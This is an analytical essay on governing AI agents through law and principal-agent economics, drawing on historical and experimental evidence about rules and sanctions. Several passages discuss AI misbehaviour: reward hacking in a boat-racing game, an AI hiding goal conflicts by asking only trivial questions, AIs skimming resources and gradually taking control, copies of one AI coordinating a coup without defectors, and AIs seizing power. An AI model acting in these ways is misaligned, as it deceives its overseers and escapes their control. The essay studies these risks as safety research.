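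Boeglin is harder to classify because he wants law to help with the whole task. In the hotel example, the law of authority would require ChatGPT to get permission before booking. Duties to a principal would require it to serve the user, even if another room earned OpenAI a higher commission. Contract law's methods for finding out what people meant would help it weigh the user's words against past bookings and normal business practice. Criminal law would forbid it from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

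Caputo, Boeglin and O'Keefe all helped write *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, so they agree that law is useful, but they differ over its main use. Boeglin criticizes earlier writers for treating law only as a limit on what an AI may do, when it could also guide the AI's choices among legal options. For example, a law-following agent choosing between two hotels knows not to hack the booking system, but it could legally book either one, and Boeglin wants law to help it choose. Caputo is more concerned with how an AI should interpret the rules it has, whatever their source.

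Grace's point about checking is a reason to prefer O'Keefe's approach when the aim is to prevent serious harm. Boeglin's approach would help with many more everyday decisions, but an agent could follow it faithfully and still make mistakes, such as booking the wrong hotel.

### Why human contracts can leave so much out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, which assign a value to each action an AI could take in each situation. In theory, an employer could write a complete contract that set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, so that the worker always had a reason to do what the employer wanted. But even 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the road is open, combine into more than a million situations.

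Contracts also have gaps because careful drafting costs money, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties may prefer to settle a question once they know more. Most of these reasons apply to reward functions too. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the AI scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mismatches are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

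Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It trained in an empty room, and now a vase is in the way. Its reward doesn't depend on the vase, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. She knows that her contract has implied terms, which courts and custom supply. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

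Designers can't make a robot that carries boxes behave well just by adding the rule "don't break vases", because whether breaking a vase is wrong depends on the situation. People may not care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but they may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to those patients. A human worker handles such cases by predicting what the people around her would condemn, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI to do the same. Because it is hard to punish a robot with fines or lost friendships, they suggest building in something like a conscience, so that the robot counts it as a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong.

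Suppose, for example, that the robot gets 10 points for delivering a box and loses 2 points for the extra time it takes to walk around the vase, which leaves 8. The penalty for doing something people would condemn is 50 points, and the robot estimates a 95% chance that people would condemn breaking the vase. Going straight ahead is then worth 10 − (0.95 × 50) = −37.5 points, so the robot takes the detour. In the medical emergency, the penalty for delay is 6 points and the chance of condemnation is only 5%. The detour is now worth 10 − 6 = 4 points and going straight ahead is worth 10 − (0.05 × 50) = 7.5, so the robot breaks the vase.

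If the designers had set the penalty at 2 instead of 50, the robot would have broken the vase in the ordinary case as well, because 10 − (0.95 × 2) = 8.1, which is more than 8. It would have predicted people's reactions just as accurately, but the penalty would have been too small to change its choice. Since 2018, language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text written by people, so predicting disapproval is probably now the easier half of the problem. Making an AI give that disapproval enough weight is the same difficulty that Johnston's critics raised about instilling respect for the law.

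Economists also have advice on what to reward. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a clinic that rewarded its purchasing agent only for low prices would probably get worse gloves. But a fixed salary works because teachers usually have other reasons to teach well. If designers weaken the reward for low prices, they have to give the agent some other reason to find good gloves.

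Another suggestion is modeled on selling a firm to its manager, who then bears the full cost of bad decisions. An AI that tags photographs for a social network might earn rewards for the health of the whole business as well as for accurate tags. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on many measures. The broader reward would give the AI an incentive to avoid harms that cost the company money, but, like the company, it would have no such incentive to avoid other harms.

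Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about AIs that might resist changes to their goals. They suggest watching how willingly an AI asks for human input. An AI whose goals differ greatly from its owner's has more to lose when the owner overrules it, so it should be more reluctant to ask. They acknowledge, however, that a clever AI could ask often about trivial matters and keep quiet about important ones.

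### What principal-agent economics can predict

Economists have studied disloyal and lazy agents for decades, so their models might show how much people could lose by delegating work to AI. Economists measure part of this loss as an agency rent, the amount an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to make it do the job. For example, an AI that needed 100 units of computing power for a task might ask for 102 and use the other 2 for its own purposes.

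The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AIs gradually gain influence until people lose control. Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this fear doesn't fit what economists have found about agency failures. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. He thought Hanson was assuming that institutions or rivals could stop AIs from doing the same.

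Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked into the dispute and consulted several economists. They concluded that Christiano's story is compatible with the economic models because it doesn't need unusually high rents. If AIs did $5 trillion of work a year and kept 2% of its value, no customer would lose much on any job, but the AIs would gain $100 billion a year. The models can help estimate the share AIs would keep, but they don't cover what the AIs would do with the money.

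Competition could keep rents low, because copying an AI is much easier than training another human expert. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring would raise rents. Carlier and Davidson thought it would be worth building new models of these effects, since rents are how AIs could become rich.

They were much less hopeful about accidents that surprise the designers. In computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, people ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. A principal who knew about the catalyst would have forbidden it, so these models leave out the ignorance that causes the disaster. Economists could add the catalyst as an action the principal doesn't know about, but the harm would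 then follow directly from that assumption.

The models also rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. They didn't describe how they searched, as one reader pointed out, so they may have missed some. They also warned that small changes in the assumptions can greatly alter these models' results, and that most of the models assume a court will enforce the contract.

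Hanson replied that he had only put the burden of argument on people who say AI will be radically different from the agents economists have studied. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that simple models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. He is right that such ignorance is common. A homeowner may not know how a builder could cheat her, but she can hire a surveyor who does. People supervising an AI more capable than any human would have no equivalent expert, except perhaps another AI.

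*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more favorable to the economic approach. It argues that economists already have terms for several kinds of AI scheming, the secret pursuit of goals that the principal doesn't share. Using economists' work could save AI researchers from reinventing old ideas, especially when AI agents delegate work to one another and none is much more capable than the rest. But it doesn't solve the problem Carlier and Davidson raise of a principal who can't imagine what the agent might do.

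### Bad laws and legal harms

An AI that always obeyed the law would obey bad laws too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* says that a well-aligned system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but that the answer is less clear for a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. An AI that refused to apply the tax would be choosing which laws count, and a legal order is supposed to prevent powerful parties from doing that. The paper suggests international human rights law as a possible guide. This would rule out some terrible laws, but someone would still have to interpret the rights, and a national court might disagree with that interpretation.

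Perfect obedience can be harmful even when the law is reasonable. Most people would want a self-driving car to break the speed limit if its passenger urgently needed a hospital. Legal systems often excuse such violations, so an AI that understood the law well might speed. It would then need to tell whether an emergency was real, because a passenger in a hurry would have a reason to fake one.

Many harmful actions are also legal. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use an AI agent to buy 100 boxes of gloves a month, and a rumour of a shortage spreads. Each agent buys three months' supply, so orders jump from 100,000 boxes to 300,000 and cause the shortage. Every agent is loyal to its clinic and none breaks the law. People hoard too, but AI agents could all place their orders within seconds, before any official noticed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* therefore calls legal compliance a lower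 bound for good behaviour, which is more defensible than Johnston's view that law and ethics are essentially the same.

### Intent and loopholes

Many crimes require a guilty state of mind, and it isn't clear what this means for an AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes two responses. Lawmakers could write new definitions of intent or a "reasonable robot" standard, or developers could design agents to avoid conduct that would be illegal if a person did it.

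The second response doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Suppose the clinic's agent tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price when no such offer exists. A person who said this might have committed fraud if she knew it was false, but probably not if she had misread an email. To compare the agent with a person, a court would still have to decide whether the agent "knew". Rules about outward conduct, such as a ban on entering a computer system without permission, are easier to apply. Developers could start with these, but such rules would leave out much of what the law forbids.

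Loopholes are a harder problem when the AI is good at law. Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. He expects it to find new tricks, including some that people never notice. Human lawyers look for loopholes too, but a lawyer can use one for only so many clients, while an AI could use it millions of times before a legislature closed it.

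Kolt uses two old views of legal obedience to explain the problem. Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about the consequences of breaking it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that in a healthy legal system people also accept the rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An AI like Holmes's bad man would use every loophole it found. An AI that accepted the law in Hart's sense might also respect the law's purpose, even when nobody was watching.

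Kolt admits that nobody knows whether developers can build an AI of Hart's kind. Developers would also find it hard to tell the two kinds apart by testing. They don't always make legality an absolute requirement. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws, but Kolt notes that legal compliance isn't among the "hard constraints" in the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026.

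### When AI helps write the law

AI already helps write some legal texts and rules, although all these proposals treat law as something people write and AI follows. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that some US federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists several Claude models among its authors and says they often wrote the first draft.

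A legislature can reject a bad draft, but an AI that helped write rules for AI agents could still make them more lenient, for example by loosening restrictions on the cryptocurrency transactions that agents use. Even without a secret plan, a slight bias in the model could have this effect. Kolt also worries that a few companies' models will do most of this legal work. If the system that drafts a statute and the system that helps a judge interpret it use the same underlying model, they may have the same blind spots, and the judge is less likely to catch a mistake.

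Companies have long influenced the laws that govern them, and legal systems have coped with this, though not always well. AI could also produce law faster than people can read it, or in a form they can't understand. The purchasing agent's clinic couldn't object to a new rule on medical supplies if the rule changed every hour. Hadfield and Weingast's boycott would also fail, because it depends on public and stable rules.

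*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests limiting AI's role in lawmaking and keeping important legal decisions with people. A human vote on every bill would formally satisfy this suggestion, but would protect people very little if legislators relied on an AI's summary to know what they were voting for.

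## Historical evidence on law among people with different values

Proposals to govern AI through law rely on law's success with people. Hanson's emigrant trusts the courts of her new country because courts have protected strangers before, and Johnston considers law time-tested. The historical record is long enough to check some of these claims. In many societies, people with clashing aims have lived peacefully under the same rules, though in others a strong group has used the rules to rob a weak one.

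Some people argue that law must work because it has lasted for thousands of years in societies that had little else in common. Others argue that legal rules improve over time, much as a species adapts, so old rules contain more wisdom than a designer could supply. The second claim matters more to AI developers because, if it is true, they could train an AI to follow an old rule without knowing what the rule is for.

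### What law's long survival proves

Law's survival is some evidence that it helps people, since an institution that helped nobody would probably have disappeared by now. But people who cite this evidence are looking mostly at the legal orders that survived. If 1,000 societies each set up courts, and 5% of the remaining legal orders collapsed into civil war or tyranny every decade, about 77 would be left after 500 years. A visitor to those 77 would find that law had kept the peace for five centuries in every one, though it had failed in the other 923. To judge how well law works, she would also have to count the failures and any societies that kept order through custom and kinship and never had courts.

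The failure rate matters more for AI than it did for these societies. When one country's legal order collapses, its neighbours survive and its people can rebuild, often by copying another country's constitution. If an AI overthrew the legal order everywhere, no country would have a working one to copy.

A law can also last because it serves the people strong enough to maintain it. The Code of Hammurabi, nearly 3,800 years old, prescribes death for anyone who hides a runaway slave. Slavery stayed legal in much of the world for most of the time since, and Brazil abolished it only in 1888. Slave laws were public, stable and enforced by courts. They met every test of a working legal order except benefiting the enslaved people they bound, who were in the same position as Carol in the boycott model. Law could therefore last another thousand years among AIs without benefiting people.

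### Whether lawsuits weed out bad rules

The idea that rules improve comes mainly from economists who study the common law, the rules that judges in countries such as England and the United States make by deciding cases. These economists call a rule efficient if it produces the largest total gain for the people it affects, however that gain is divided. Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, suggested in 1973 that common-law judges promote efficiency. Four years later, Paul Rubin and George Priest separately argued that the law could become efficient even if judges weren't trying to make it so. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998) reviews both arguments and what became of them.

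Suppose a rule makes a railway spend $10 million a year to prevent sparks that would do $4 million of damage to crops. When a farmer sues, the railway could pay him to drop the case, but the rule would still be there when the next farmer sued. Only a judgment can change the rule, and overturning it would save the railway $10 million a year while costing the farmers only $4 million, so the railway has good reason to fight for one. Priest's version doesn't need a party with an interest in future cases. He argued that bad rules cause bigger losses, and that people with more at stake are more likely to go to trial. In both versions, bad rules come before judges more often and so have more chances to be overturned.

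Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, worked out where this process ends. Suppose each of 100 states has either a good rule or a bad one. In each period, someone takes the bad rule to trial in 20% of the states that have it, and the good rule in 5% of the states that have it. Judges decide by tossing a coin, so 10% of the bad rules turn good each period and 2.5% of the good rules turn bad. If half the states start with each rule, about five switch to the good rule in the first period and one or two switch away. The numbers balance when 80 states have the good rule, because two states then switch in each direction.

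The good rule therefore holds 80% of the time in the long run, even though no judge has tried to improve the law. It never holds everywhere, because someone occasionally challenges it and the coin lands the wrong way. Respect for precedent changes only how fast the rule spreads. If judges follow precedent nine times out of ten and toss the coin otherwise, the good rule still ends up in 80 states, but takes about ten times as long.

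Judges with a preference can undo all this. Miceli's general result, in simpler notation, is:

share of good rules = bj / [bj + g(1 − j)]

Here b is how often the bad rule goes to trial, g is how often the good rule does, and j is the proportion of judges who favour the good rule. If b is 20% and g is 5%, the courts will have the good rule half the time when only one judge in five favours it, and 31% of the time when only one in ten does.

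The formula also depends on who can afford to sue. In Miceli's model, victims who expect to lose are less likely to go to trial, so a rule under which they have no hope of winning may seldom come before a judge, even if it causes many accidents. Suppose the bad rule goes to trial in only 2% of periods, because its victims are poor, while the good rule still goes to trial in 5%. If judges chose between the two rules at random with equal odds, the good rule would be in force only 29% of the time.

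The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a similar criticism in 1982. He argued that the law could come to favour whichever side could most easily organise and pay for lawsuits, whether or not the result was efficient. William Landes and Posner had pointed out that an unsuccessful challenge can strengthen a bad precedent. Hadfield, who later helped design the boycott model, argued that judges see too biased a sample of disputes to find efficient rules even if they want to. Zywicki, another law professor, thinks models like Rubin's and Priest's stress the litigants who want new rules. He looks instead at the conditions under which courts supply them. Rubin himself concluded that the evolutionary models had failed to explain why the common law was efficient, perhaps because it was less efficient than Posner believed.

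Cheap AI lawyers could change who sues. They might help poor victims challenge rules they now have to put up with, but they might also let a large company challenge every rule it dislikes in every state at once. The argument gives no general reason to expect the first effect to be larger.

### How one rule developed in American courts

Posner later helped to test his own idea in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010), which traced the "economic loss rule" through construction disputes. Under this rule, if a builder fits windows badly and the rain gets in, the owner can't sue him in tort (the law of wrongs that don't depend on a contract) for the cost of refitting them. She has to rely on whatever their contract says. If the rain also ruins her furniture, she can sue in tort. The reasoning is that owners and builders can agree on who bears such risks, and they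 know their business better than a judge does.

Construction makes a good test because it is similar across the United States and its technology changed little over the period. A rule that is efficient in Utah should also be efficient in Colorado. Niblett and colleagues searched a legal database for every relevant state appeal decision from 1970 to 2005 and found 461. They recorded whether each court applied the rule, made an exception that most states accept (such as one for fraud), or made an exception that courts elsewhere had rejected. If the law was moving towards an efficient rule, exceptions of the last kind should have disappeared.

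For about 25 years they seemed to be doing so. By the mid-1990s, courts were making these unusual exceptions in only about 10% of cases. Then the trend reversed, even in disputes where the parties had a written contract. Niblett and colleagues admit that ten years earlier they would have reported that the law had settled on the rule with its usual exceptions. They found no economic change that explained the reversal.

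The states didn't converge with one another either. New York's courts made some kind of exception to the rule in 16% of cases and California's in 53%. California was becoming stricter while Florida was becoming more lenient. Colorado's courts let property owners sue builders in situations where neighbouring Utah's did not. Neither the judges' politics nor the way states chose them explained the differences. In 1986 the US Supreme Court strongly endorsed the rule in a shipping case. State courts weren't bound by that decision but cited it often for a while, before its influence faded.

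Niblett and colleagues can't rule out that some of the unusual exceptions were right on the facts, since judges may know more about each case than a researcher can record. However, the judges who heard the facts also disagreed more often in these cases. At least one judge dissented in 19% of them, compared with 9% of the cases with an accepted exception.

States showed some sign of learning from experience. A state's first ten decisions were more likely than its later ones to contain an unusual exception, and states with more cases made fewer such exceptions. But states with ten or more cases in the sample still accounted for 76% of the decisions since 1997 that applied an unusual exception.

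The study gives little support to the suspicion that strong parties had captured this rule. Courts made unusual exceptions in 17.6% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, but in only 7.4% of cases where both were strong. The figure was also 17.6% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, which suggests that courts weren't simply sympathetic to weak plaintiffs. There were only 34 such cases, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

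One rule on the disputed border between contract and tort can't represent all of law, and less controversial rules may settle faster. Still, these results make it hard to treat existing law as tested wisdom. An AI trained on Colorado's decisions would learn a different rule than an AI trained on Utah's, and the history doesn't show which rule is better.

The evidence is stronger for law as a way to coordinate. Over the whole period, courts applied the rule with its usual exceptions about 88% of the time, so a builder could plan around it. Ann and Bob needed predictable rules, even if those rules were mediocre. An AI agent hired by a building firm could also plan around the rule, provided it checked which state it was in.

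### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking tickets because diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses this to study how diplomats from 149 countries treated parking rules when there was no penalty for breaking them, and how they behaved once there was one.

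Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking a driveway or business entrance. Kuwait's nine diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, and Egypt's 24 averaged 141. Diplomats from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none.

These differences matched survey ratings of corruption in the diplomats' home countries. Going from Nigeria's rating to Norway's corresponded to about an 80% drop in tickets. The pattern held for cars parked late at night and far from the UN, so the demands of the job don't explain it. Fisman and Miguel also looked for signs that governments were punishing their diplomats for parking violations. They found little press coverage in Europe, and no evidence that diplomats who offended early in their posting went home sooner.

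In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to remove the diplomatic plates from any car with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city penalized 30 countries as a warning to the others. The average country's unpaid tickets fell by 98%, from about 196 a year to fewer than four a year over the next three years. Kuwait's fell from 249 per diplomat to about one for all its diplomats combined. The estimated fall is still above 96% when paid tickets are included, so diplomats were getting fewer tickets, not just paying more of them. Tickets had also dropped after the attacks of September 2001, and there was no comparison group, but the fall in late 2002 was so large and sudden that enforcement is by far the most likely cause.

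This is good evidence for Hanson's view. The city didn't have to change anyone's values. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still got more tickets, and the gap was proportionally about as wide as before, but there were now so few tickets that hardly any New Yorkers would have noticed.

The record of the well-behaved diplomats is less reassuring for anyone who plans to rely on an AI's good character. The longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid. The proportional increase was fastest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a very low level, and nearly all of their increase came before 2002. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats grew bolder as they learned what they could get away with. An AI agent that keeps memories or continues training after release might learn the same thing, and its good behaviour in the first month would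 then be weak evidence of how it will behave in the third year.

Parking rules are unusually easy to enforce. An illegally parked car stays where it is until an officer walks past, and a driver who loses his plates has lost something he uses every day. Illegal parking also gives the driver no power over the city. An AI that could hide what it did, or that didn't need anything the authorities could withdraw, could break rules without being punished, as the diplomats could before 2002.

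Dependence may have helped even then. Countries that received economic aid from the United States had about half as many unpaid tickets as otherwise similar countries. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to goodwill, though worry about losing the money would have the same effect.

The type of penalty also matters for companies, which in some ways resemble AI agents more than diplomats do. A company can't go to prison, and it may treat a fine as another business cost. Suppose a company saves $10 million a year by dumping a factory's waste, inspectors catch it one year in ten, and the fine is $50 million. The expected fine is only $5 million a year, so the company gains by offending again after each conviction. With a fine of $100 million, it would break even. But if a second conviction closed the factory, the owners would risk losing everything they expected to earn from it. New York's penalty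 worked more like a closure because it took away the diplomats' license plates instead of adding to the fines they were already ignoring.

Regulators could similarly cut off an AI agent's access to payment systems or computing power. The owner might then start an identical agent under a new name, just as owners of a banned company sometimes reopen it under a new name. To prevent this, the penalty would have to apply to the owner and to every copy of the agent.

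### Conquerors who kept their own law

New York's government was always stronger than the diplomats' drivers, so colonial history is a better guide to what happens when the stronger side can rewrite the law. Assadi thinks this history supports his view that strong groups usually leave most of a weaker group's property alone. In his account, the worst thefts happened when two societies with very different technology and no shared legal system met suddenly. He therefore expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside people.

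Assadi's most important case is the Cherokee. President Jefferson encouraged Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming. They would then need less land, and the government could take the rest without, in Jefferson's view, harming them. Assadi says this policy worked well for the Cherokee until President Jackson abandoned it and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He considers the removal a mistake even from the settlers' point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to believe American promises and the later wars were more expensive.

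The case weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. The Cherokee had a long relationship with the more powerful United States before their removal. They had treaties with it, farmed much as their neighbours did and adopted a written constitution in 1827. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee territory. That ruling should have been decisive, but the removal went ahead anyway. Gradual integration and a shared court had given the Cherokee a good legal claim, but nobody with power was willing to enforce it.

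In Assadi's theory, robbing one group makes everyone else afraid of being next. But when Georgia gave away Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, the winners didn't conclude that their own farms would be next, because they could see exactly which group was being robbed. The harms Assadi describes were probably real, but they fell mainly on the people who fought the later wars, and the families who got the land had no reason to consider them. A group of AIs could similarly profit from robbing people and leave other AIs to deal with the loss of trust.

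Both sides were also human, which may have slowed the theft. Many white Americans opposed the removal on moral grounds, and the bill that authorised it only narrowly passed the House of Representatives. AIs might have less sympathy for people than white Americans had for the Cherokee, or more if developers succeed in training them to care, and we can't tell which from this case.

Assadi considers Tasmania the case most like a rational, total theft. By his account, rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had lost most of their technology by the time Europeans arrived. He says the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with, killed many Tasmanians in a short war and removed the rest, who gradually died out. But Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community descended from the island's first people. Some negotiation was also evidently possible, because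 in the early 1830s the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to persuade the survivors to leave for Flinders Island. Assadi has suggested that people will be safer than animals because AIs can talk to us, but the colonists could talk to the Tasmanians and still took the land, which is a reason to doubt that talking is enough.

India fits his theory better. He points out that the British never confiscated all Indian property, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. However, the British were a tiny minority who depended on Indian farmers for taxes and Indian soldiers for security, much as the AIs Salib and Goldstein describe depend on human workers. British restraint is therefore weak evidence of how AIs would treat people whose work they no longer needed.

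The princes' experience after the British left is closer to that situation. When the princes joined their states to independent India, the new government promised them annual payments, known as privy purses, and wrote the promise into the constitution. By then they had given up their territories and had very little to bargain with. In 1971, parliament amended the constitution and stopped the payments. Assadi thinks the other 49 states wouldn't do something like this to Alaska. Indian property law didn't collapse, because everyone else knew the change applied only to princes. Many princes kept their palaces and other private wealth, which is some comfort for people who hope to live off what they own.

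### Revolutions and land reform

Assadi also argues that expropriation ruins the economy, so even successful thieves lose. His example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and abolished private trade. Trotsky later recalled that Lenin expected socialism to triumph within six months. The economy collapsed instead, and within a few years Lenin gave up trying to abolish property.

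Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of fighting Germany, as Assadi mentions, so we can't attribute the whole collapse to confiscation. But requisitions could easily have made it worse, because a peasant who expects soldiers to take his surplus grain has no reason to grow any. The same reasoning wouldn't protect people who had stopped producing anything, because robbing them would reduce production only if it frightened those who still worked.

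Lenin's retreat did little for the victims either. From 1921, peasants could sell their surplus again and small traders could reopen their shops, but the old landowners didn't get their estates back. The Bolsheviks restored enough property to revive production, and most of the people they had robbed were no longer needed for that. Their mistake is also a warning that people will steal if they expect to gain from it, even when the theft ends up hurting them.

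Governments have also taken property from rentiers, people who live on what they own, without wrecking the economy. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made landlords sell much of their rented farmland at low prices and passed it on to the tenants. All three economies then grew quickly. The reforms had clear limits, so factory owners could tell that their factories were safe. The new landowners also had more reason to improve the land. People living off their savings among AIs would resemble the landlords more than the Russian peasants. They might lose most of their income in an orderly reform that other owners found reassuring.

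Assadi's remaining examples are slave revolts, which he uses to argue that AIs without rights would have a reason to unite against everyone who had rights. Rebel slaves crucified captured Romans during Spartacus's revolt, and in 1804 Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there. These cases make it plausible that people with nothing to lose will take terrible risks. They don't show how often this happens, and Roman slavery outlasted Spartacus by centuries. Slave owners kept control partly by making revolt hopeless, which wouldn't work against AIs that could expect to win.

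### Armies that obey weaker governments

In most countries, the army has the weapons to remove the government in a day. Yet many generals accept budget cuts from civilian leaders and retire when told to. This should encourage anyone who hopes to supervise AIs stronger than people, but armies have also seized power many times.

India and Pakistan divided the British Indian Army between them in 1947, so their officers had similar training and traditions. Pakistan's generals took power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never have. India had a better-organised ruling party, and its governments kept the army, navy and air force under separate chiefs, which made it harder for one commander to speak for all three. Comparing two countries can't show which of these mattered more, but it does suggest that training people to obey isn't enough, and that the arrangements around them can decide whether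 they keep obeying. An AI developer might draw the same conclusion about a well-trained model.

Human plotters also risk being reported by the people they recruit, a problem that AIs might not face. If an officer needs ten commanders to overthrow the government, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is only about 35%. If the ten were instead copies of one AI that would all make the same choice, that chance would be 90%. Governments that divide their forces are trying to keep such choices independent. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to split sensitive work between models from different developers, which would help only if the models didn't learn to cooperate with one another.

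Armies have other reasons to obey that wouldn't apply to an AI that ran its own supply chain. Soldiers depend on civilians for food, pay and ammunition, they have families in the towns they would have to occupy, and the leaders of a failed coup can expect prison or death. But as long as people control an AI's electricity and chips, they have some of the leverage over it that a government has over its army.

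Countries usually survive coups. Chile's army overthrew the elected government in 1973, but the military ruler, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990. He was 74 by then and would soon have needed a successor anyway. An AI that seized power wouldn't age, and it wouldn't need to hold a vote on whether it should stay.

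## Experiments on rules and sanctions with people and AI agents

Experimenters can change one rule, keep everything else the same and watch what people do. Historians can't rerun the removal of the Cherokee with a stronger court to see what would have changed. But the stakes in a laboratory are low, since a student there risks losing some money rather than her land.

### A round of the public goods game

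Most of these experiments use the public goods game, a group form of the prisoner's dilemma. Players decide how much of their money to put into a shared project. In a common version, four players start with 20 tokens each. Every token a player contributes pays 0.4 tokens to all four players, including those who contribute nothing.

If all four contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player gets 32. If Dan keeps his tokens while the other three contribute theirs, the project pays everyone 0.4 × 60 = 24 tokens, so Dan finishes with 44 and the others with 24. Whatever the others do, Dan earns 12 more tokens by keeping his than by contributing them. If all four reason this way and contribute nothing, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of 32.

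Experimenters often add a stage in which players can punish one another. Each token a player spends takes three from the target. If each contributor spends 2 tokens on Dan, he loses 18 and finishes with 26, which is less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. Each contributor drops from 24 to 22. Each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others, the same temptation Bob faced in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model. But if one of them does, Dan loses only 12 tokens and finishes with 32, the same as if he had contributed.

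### Choosing to live with sanctions

In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 84 participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, and then decided how much to contribute. Members of the sanctioning group could afterwards pay to reward or punish one another. Players were reluctant to join that group at first, but nearly all of them ended up in it.

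In the last round, 93% of the players chose the sanctioning group. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 among the few who chose the other group. They also earned more, 51.4 tokens against 41.9. Each would have earned 52 if everyone had cooperated fully and spent nothing on sanctions, so they were hardly punishing anyone by then.

In a large group, players can sanction a free-rider at little expense to each of them. When all 12 players are in one group, each token contributed returns only 0.13 tokens to the contributor, so a free-rider gains about 17 tokens by keeping all 20 of his. Six players can cancel that gain by spending one token each. This makes a lone free-rider easy to deter if enough players are willing to help, but six players could also take as many tokens from someone who had done nothing wrong.

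Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of them. The exceptions were Oxford and Warsaw. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and they earned 42.6 tokens, compared with 41.3 for the others. In Warsaw, 83% chose sanctions, but their higher earnings could have been due to chance. The finding is solid for Europe but less certain elsewhere, because the pandemic forced the team to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi.

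This is encouraging for Hanson's argument, because nobody screened the players for good values. However, they all wanted tokens in the laboratory and could all lose them, whatever they cared about outside it. A player could also spend one token to make any other player lose three, so nobody was too strong to punish.

### When players punish the wrong people

Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, showed that the same sanctions can fail. They ran the four-player game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities:

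| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Letting participants punish each other raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind, all in the United States and Western Europe, had found an increase every time.

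The difference arose mainly because some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. Some of it looks like revenge, since players who lost tokens in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in several other cities contributors were punished about as much as free-riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

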